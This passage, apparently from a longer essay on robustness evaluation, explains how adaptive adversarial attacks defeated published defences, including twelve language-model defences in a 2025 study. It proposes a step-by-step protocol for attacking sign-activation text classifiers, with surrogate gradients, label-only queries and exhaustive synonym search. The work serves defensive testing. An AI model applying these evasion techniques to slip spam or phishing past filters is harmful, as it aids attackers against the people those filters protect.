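These theorems don't settle whether any particular film-review classifier is robust. A claim about one classifier must rest on certificates or failed attacks, and a failed attack is good evidence only if a competent attacker designed it for that classifier. Researchers have often overestimated their own attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes how adaptive attacks have broken proposed defences for more than a decade. Adversarial training has held up best, but it scales poorly to large models.

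Text defences have done no better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to get past 12 recent defences for language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12.

### Why the attacker gets to know the design

Carlini and colleagues' rule is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. One reason is that a defender can replace a leaked password in a minute, but would have to build a new classifier to replace a leaked design. Xue and Roshan published their code in 2024, so their design is already public.

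The other reason is that people tuned the existing attacks on older classifiers, so an attack may fail on a new design for reasons unrelated to robustness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) states an informal theorem that, for any given attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it without being robust. For example, making an ordinary ensemble report vote counts might stop TextFooler without removing any misclassified text from the substitution set. So somebody has to look for an attack that defeats this particular classifier, and Carlini and colleagues want the people who built the defence to try first.

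The claim must state which changes the attacker may make. This also helps the defender, because only a successful attack within those limits refutes the claim. If the claim covers only replacing words with synonyms from a list, an attack that pads a review with extra praise doesn't refute it, though it may show that the claim is too narrow to be useful.

### Thirteen defences tested again

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, each illustrating a different idea. One was for speech recognition and the others were for images. Nearly all the original papers already included an adaptive attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues read each paper and its source code, wrote down guesses about why the original attacks might have failed, and built the simplest attack that tested those guesses. Using only well-known techniques, they substantially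 lowered the accuracy of all thirteen defences. They sent their results to the teams behind the defences, and all but one team replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

Four of the thirteen have something in common with the sign ensembles. These are their accuracies on CIFAR10 photographs:

| Defence | How it works | Originally reported | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All | Keeps the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero | 50.0% | 0.16% |
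| Error Correcting Codes | Combines classifiers that each learn a different two-way split of the labels | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble Diversity | Trains several networks to disagree | 48.4% | 0% |
| EMPIR | Takes a majority vote of three networks, two of them with low-precision numbers | 13.5% | 1.5% |

The two EMPIR figures come from attacks with different limits. The original attack could change each colour value by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the new one did more damage with a limit of only 0.031.

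k-Winners Take All is the closest to a sign activation. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are the largest, so the network's scores jump about and the gradient at any one point is useless. Its designers wanted this. Tramèr and colleagues got around it by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, which smoothed out the jumps and left the general direction. The 50% in the table was for a version with adversarial training, so the new activation had made that training nearly worthless.

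The Ensemble Diversity defence failed under more thorough testing with ordinary attacks. Its original evaluation ran the main attacks for ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times cut it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original, succeeded on the remaining images.

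Against EMPIR, the attackers averaged the three networks' probabilities and followed the gradient of the average. The attack worked, although the average isn't quite the right target, since fooling two of the three networks is enough to change the majority vote. Another defence relied so heavily on random numbers that it mislabelled the same unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could keep resubmitting it.

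At least one defence partly withstood the attacks. Tramèr and colleagues had expected this design, built from adversarially trained detectors, to resist them. They lowered the accuracy of its two versions from 30% to 11% and from 55% to 37%, and then stopped. Doubling the number of steps and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point, and the defence was simple enough that they saw no sign of gradient masking. They claim only that the original tests hadn't shown the thirteen ideas to work, not that the ideas are worthless.

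Running a standard package of attacks would not have been enough. AutoAttack, the best automated tool of the time, had been tried on four of the same defences. On two of them it succeeded only partly, while the tailored attacks succeeded completely.

### Checking the attack

An attack may fail because it is weak rather than because the classifier is robust. Carlini and colleagues list checks that would have exposed many weak attacks, and most of these checks also apply to text.

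The easiest check is to double the number of steps or queries. If the success rate goes up, the attack hadn't finished. The success rate should also rise when the attacker may change more words. With no limit, it should reach 100%, and if it doesn't, the search is broken. For a film review, "no limit" means that the attacker may replace any word with any other, and so can turn a positive review into one that really is negative.

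The test of Error Correcting Codes failed a version of this check. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy when each colour value could change by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is enough to turn every photograph the same grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which scores 10% with ten categories. They took the drop in accuracy as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy that stayed so far above 10% was evidence of masking.

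Carlini and colleagues also want researchers to compare white-box attacks with weaker ones text by text. If a label-only attack fools the classifier on a review where the white-box attack failed, something is wrong with the white-box attack, even if its average is better. They also suggest comparing against random search, with a few hundred thousand random tries on each of about a hundred inputs. Anyone who writes a new attack should first test it on a classifier known to be weak, because an attack that doesn't work will make every defence look good.

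An evaluation should also combine the results of different attacks text by text. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 30% of reviews. If they succeed on the same reviews, the classifier withstands both on 70% of reviews, but if they succeed on entirely different ones, it withstands both on only 40%. Reporting only each attack's success rate hides this difference.

Carlini and colleagues warn against judging a defence by whether it satisfies every item on the list, because some useless defences probably would and some of the strongest known defences don't.

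### A protocol for the sign networks

No one appears to have tested Xue and Roshan's text networks this way. The protocol proposed below suits the averaged network, SCD01, because that network is small enough to analyse in several ways.

1. Fix the substitution set before attacking. A short list, such as Jia and colleagues' eight neighbours per word, would test robustness to close synonyms. A longer one, using TextFooler's 50 neighbours, would show what happens when the attacker has more freedom. Any number of words may change. If the network fails only on the long list, people need to check whether the altered reviews still deserve their labels.

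2. Report clean accuracy beside a strong baseline such as BERT. If attacks with the short list push SCD01 below the 68.9% that Jia and colleagues certified for their averaged network on the same IMDB reviews, a better network already exists. The test should include the missing control, an ordinary ensemble that reports only its votes. If that does equally well, the sign units aren't responsible for the resistance.

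3. Run label-only attacks with at least 10,000 queries per text and many random starts, and keep doubling the budget until the success rate levels off. If these attacks succeed where TextFooler failed, the vote counts had probably misled TextFooler. If they fail, coarse scores are a less likely explanation, though random swaps may just be cancelling each other out.

4. Run a white-box attack through a smooth approximation of the network, and confirm each altered text on the real one. Success would mean that the network doesn't meet the second standard for those texts. Failure would be the strongest evidence so far that it does, provided that the attack passes the checks above.

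5. Train substitutes on the same data and try the texts that fool them. The substitutes should include ordinary networks and sign ensembles with other random starts. If these texts do more damage than the white-box attack, the white-box attack is faulty. If they do little damage, that is weak evidence. Tramèr and colleagues say that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they could hardly refute a claim of 51% accuracy.

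6. Search every variant of short texts. This gives the true answer for those texts and so measures how good the other attacks are.

7. Calculate an interval certificate for every text on the short list. A text with a certificate needs no further attacks from that list.

The fourth step takes the most skill. The attacker can replace sign(a) with tanh(βa), a smooth curve that also runs from −1 to +1 and gets closer to the sign function as β grows. Suppose a hidden unit's total is 0.3 and each of two swaps would lower it by 0.2. With β = 2, the attacker sees this:

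| | Total | Sign unit | Smooth version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.3 | +1 | 0.54 |
| After one swap | 0.1 | +1 | 0.20 |
| After both swaps | −0.1 | −1 | −0.20 |

The sign unit's output doesn't show that the first swap helped, but the smooth version's does. The attacker would start with a low β, raise it gradually, and target the five networks that are easiest to flip. Five of eight votes are a majority, so effort spent on the other three would be wasted. Tramèr and colleagues call an objective consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack, and an average over all eight networks would not be consistent.

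The sixth step takes less computation for SCD01 than for most classifiers. In the earlier example of ten replaceable words with five synonyms each, a program can go through all 60 million variants by changing one word at a time. For each variant, it only has to update the eight networks' 160 hidden totals and count the votes. That takes about 20 billion simple operations in total, or less than a minute on a laptop, so a thousand such sentences would take less than a day.

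Suppose this search finds a misclassified variant for 300 of the sentences, and the white-box attack had found one for 290 of them. The attack then misses about one in 30, so its results on long reviews deserve some trust, though it could still miss more there because long reviews have far more combinations to search. If it had found variants for only 100 of the 300, its results on long reviews would deserve very little trust, because an attack that misses so many short sentences would probably do no better on long ones.

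If certified accuracy were 60% and accuracy after all the attacks were 63%, the question would be nearly settled for this substitution set. If they were 10% and 60%, nobody could tell whether the network is robust or the attacks are weak, and the next step would be to improve both the certificates and the attacks.

### What a thousand failures prove

Suppose an attack fails on all of 1,000 randomly chosen texts. If its true success rate on texts of this kind is p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^1000. Setting this equal to 5% gives

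p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

If an attack fails on all 1,000 texts tested, its success rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. With no successes in n texts, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.01% would take about 30,000 texts. If the attack succeeded on five of the 1,000, the upper limit would be about 1%.

The calculation assumes that the texts are a fair sample. If the designers adjusted the network until it resisted the attack on these 1,000 texts, the limit no longer holds, and they need to test it on new ones. Even if the limit holds, a success rate of 0.3% would give a spammer who tries the attack on 1,000 different drafts a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

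Most importantly, p applies only to one attack with one set of settings. A larger sample makes the estimate of p more precise, but it doesn't make the attack stronger. The label-only attack on Zhao and colleagues' binarized networks would not have revealed what the white-box attack did, however many images were added.

If all 1,000 randomly chosen texts were instead correctly labelled and had exact certificates, the same arithmetic would give 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of texts from the same source have any misclassified variant in the substitution set, whatever the attack. This result would not extend to texts from other sources.

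### An unbeaten public challenge

Xue and Roshan's other evidence is the challenge to attack their image classifiers, which they described in 2024 as undefeated. Cryptographers have long distrusted this kind of argument. Schneier (1998), in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, rejects the idea that a target is secure because nobody has claimed a prize for breaking it. He objects that the contests are generally unfair, nobody controls the analysis, and the prizes are poor incentives. He calculated that a $10,000 prize pays a competent cryptanalyst for two weeks at $125 an hour, which isn't enough time to get through the code. A reply on a cryptographers' mailing list, *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), adds that some people who find a weakness will keep quiet and exploit it once the product is on sale.

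Academic contests pay even less. AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge Robust Model Track* offered $250 in computing credits to each of the top 20 teams in each of three tracks. At the rate Schneier gives for a cryptanalyst, $250 would pay for two hours of work. Researchers also enter for publicity and because the problem interests them, so a small prize doesn't make a contest worthless. But when the prize is small, the organisers should report how many people tried.

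A model's unbeaten record is stronger evidence when more serious teams have tried to break it. Suppose a model is breakable and each team has a 20% chance of finding the break and reporting it. With 20 teams, the chance that the model stays unbeaten is about 1%. With two teams it is 64%, and with none it is 100%. Roshan's homepage mentions no prize, number of entrants or leaderboard, so outsiders can't tell how many serious teams have tried.

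The challenge's one strength is that it allows white-box attacks. But its definition of success demands much less of the defence, because an attack succeeds only if it brings accuracy down to almost 0% within the limit on pixel changes. By that rule, the defence would count as successful even against the group's own attack in *Accuracy of White Box and Black Box Adversarial Attacks*, which left accuracy at 31%.

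The 2017 contest *cifar10 challenge* shows how to get better evidence. The organisers first kept the network's weights secret and later released them. They published a table of attacks with names, dates and resulting accuracies. The table started with a standard attack that reduced accuracy to 47.04% in December 2017, and by August 2018 a better attack had reduced it to 44.71%. Readers could see that people had tried to break the network and that their improvements were small.

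The organizers of a similar contest for the text networks could publish the trained weights, the synonym lists and 1,000 reviews, and pay entrants for each review they get misclassified. Entrants would then have a reason to report partial successes, and the accuracy remaining after a year would be useful evidence of robustness. That evidence would still depend on who entered, so a certificate would be better wherever one is available.

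### Raising the attacker's cost

Defenders can reasonably answer that few security measures are fool-proof, and that an imperfect one is still useful if breaking it takes more time than the attacker has. Nasr and colleagues are very critical of current defences, but they still consider detectors of malicious text worth using as one layer among several, because such detectors stop some unsophisticated attackers.

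The sign networks look better by this measure. TextFooler needed an average of 686 queries per IMDB review against Xue and Roshan's ordinary ensemble and succeeded nearly every time. Against SCD01 it needed 3,279 and succeeded on 38% of the reviews, or roughly 8,700 queries per success. At the commercial price used earlier, $2.40 per thousand queries, the cost of each misclassified review rises from about $1.65 to about $21. Like a limit on queries, this increase hinders an attacker who has many texts to disguise far more than a spammer who has one.

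These figures apply only to attackers who use TextFooler unmodified. An attacker with a good substitute model might need only a few queries, and a better label-only attack could also reduce the number. Someone has to design an attack for sign networks only once. After they publish the code, as Jin and colleagues did with TextFooler, anyone can use it. A defence that increases the work needed for each attack is therefore more useful than one that merely requires a new tool, and only adaptive testing can distinguish the two.

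Attacks like these take far less computation than breaking encryption would. Nasr and colleagues argue that if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome a defence in a day, it doesn't offer the kind of security that encryption does.

The extra protection also has to be worth the lost accuracy. If attackers use TextFooler on a share s of incoming reviews, the published IMDB figures imply that BERT labels 90.9 − 77.3s per cent of all reviews correctly and SCD01 labels 82 − 31s per cent correctly. BERT therefore makes fewer mistakes unless s is above about 0.19. If a mistake on an attacked text does more harm than an ordinary one, as it may for a filter that blocks phishing, SCD01 becomes the better choice at a lower share of attacks. A site that sorts film reviews would probably do better with BERT, while a filter under constant attack might benefit from SCD01, though that choice would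 need to be based on results from adaptive attacks instead of the TextFooler figures.
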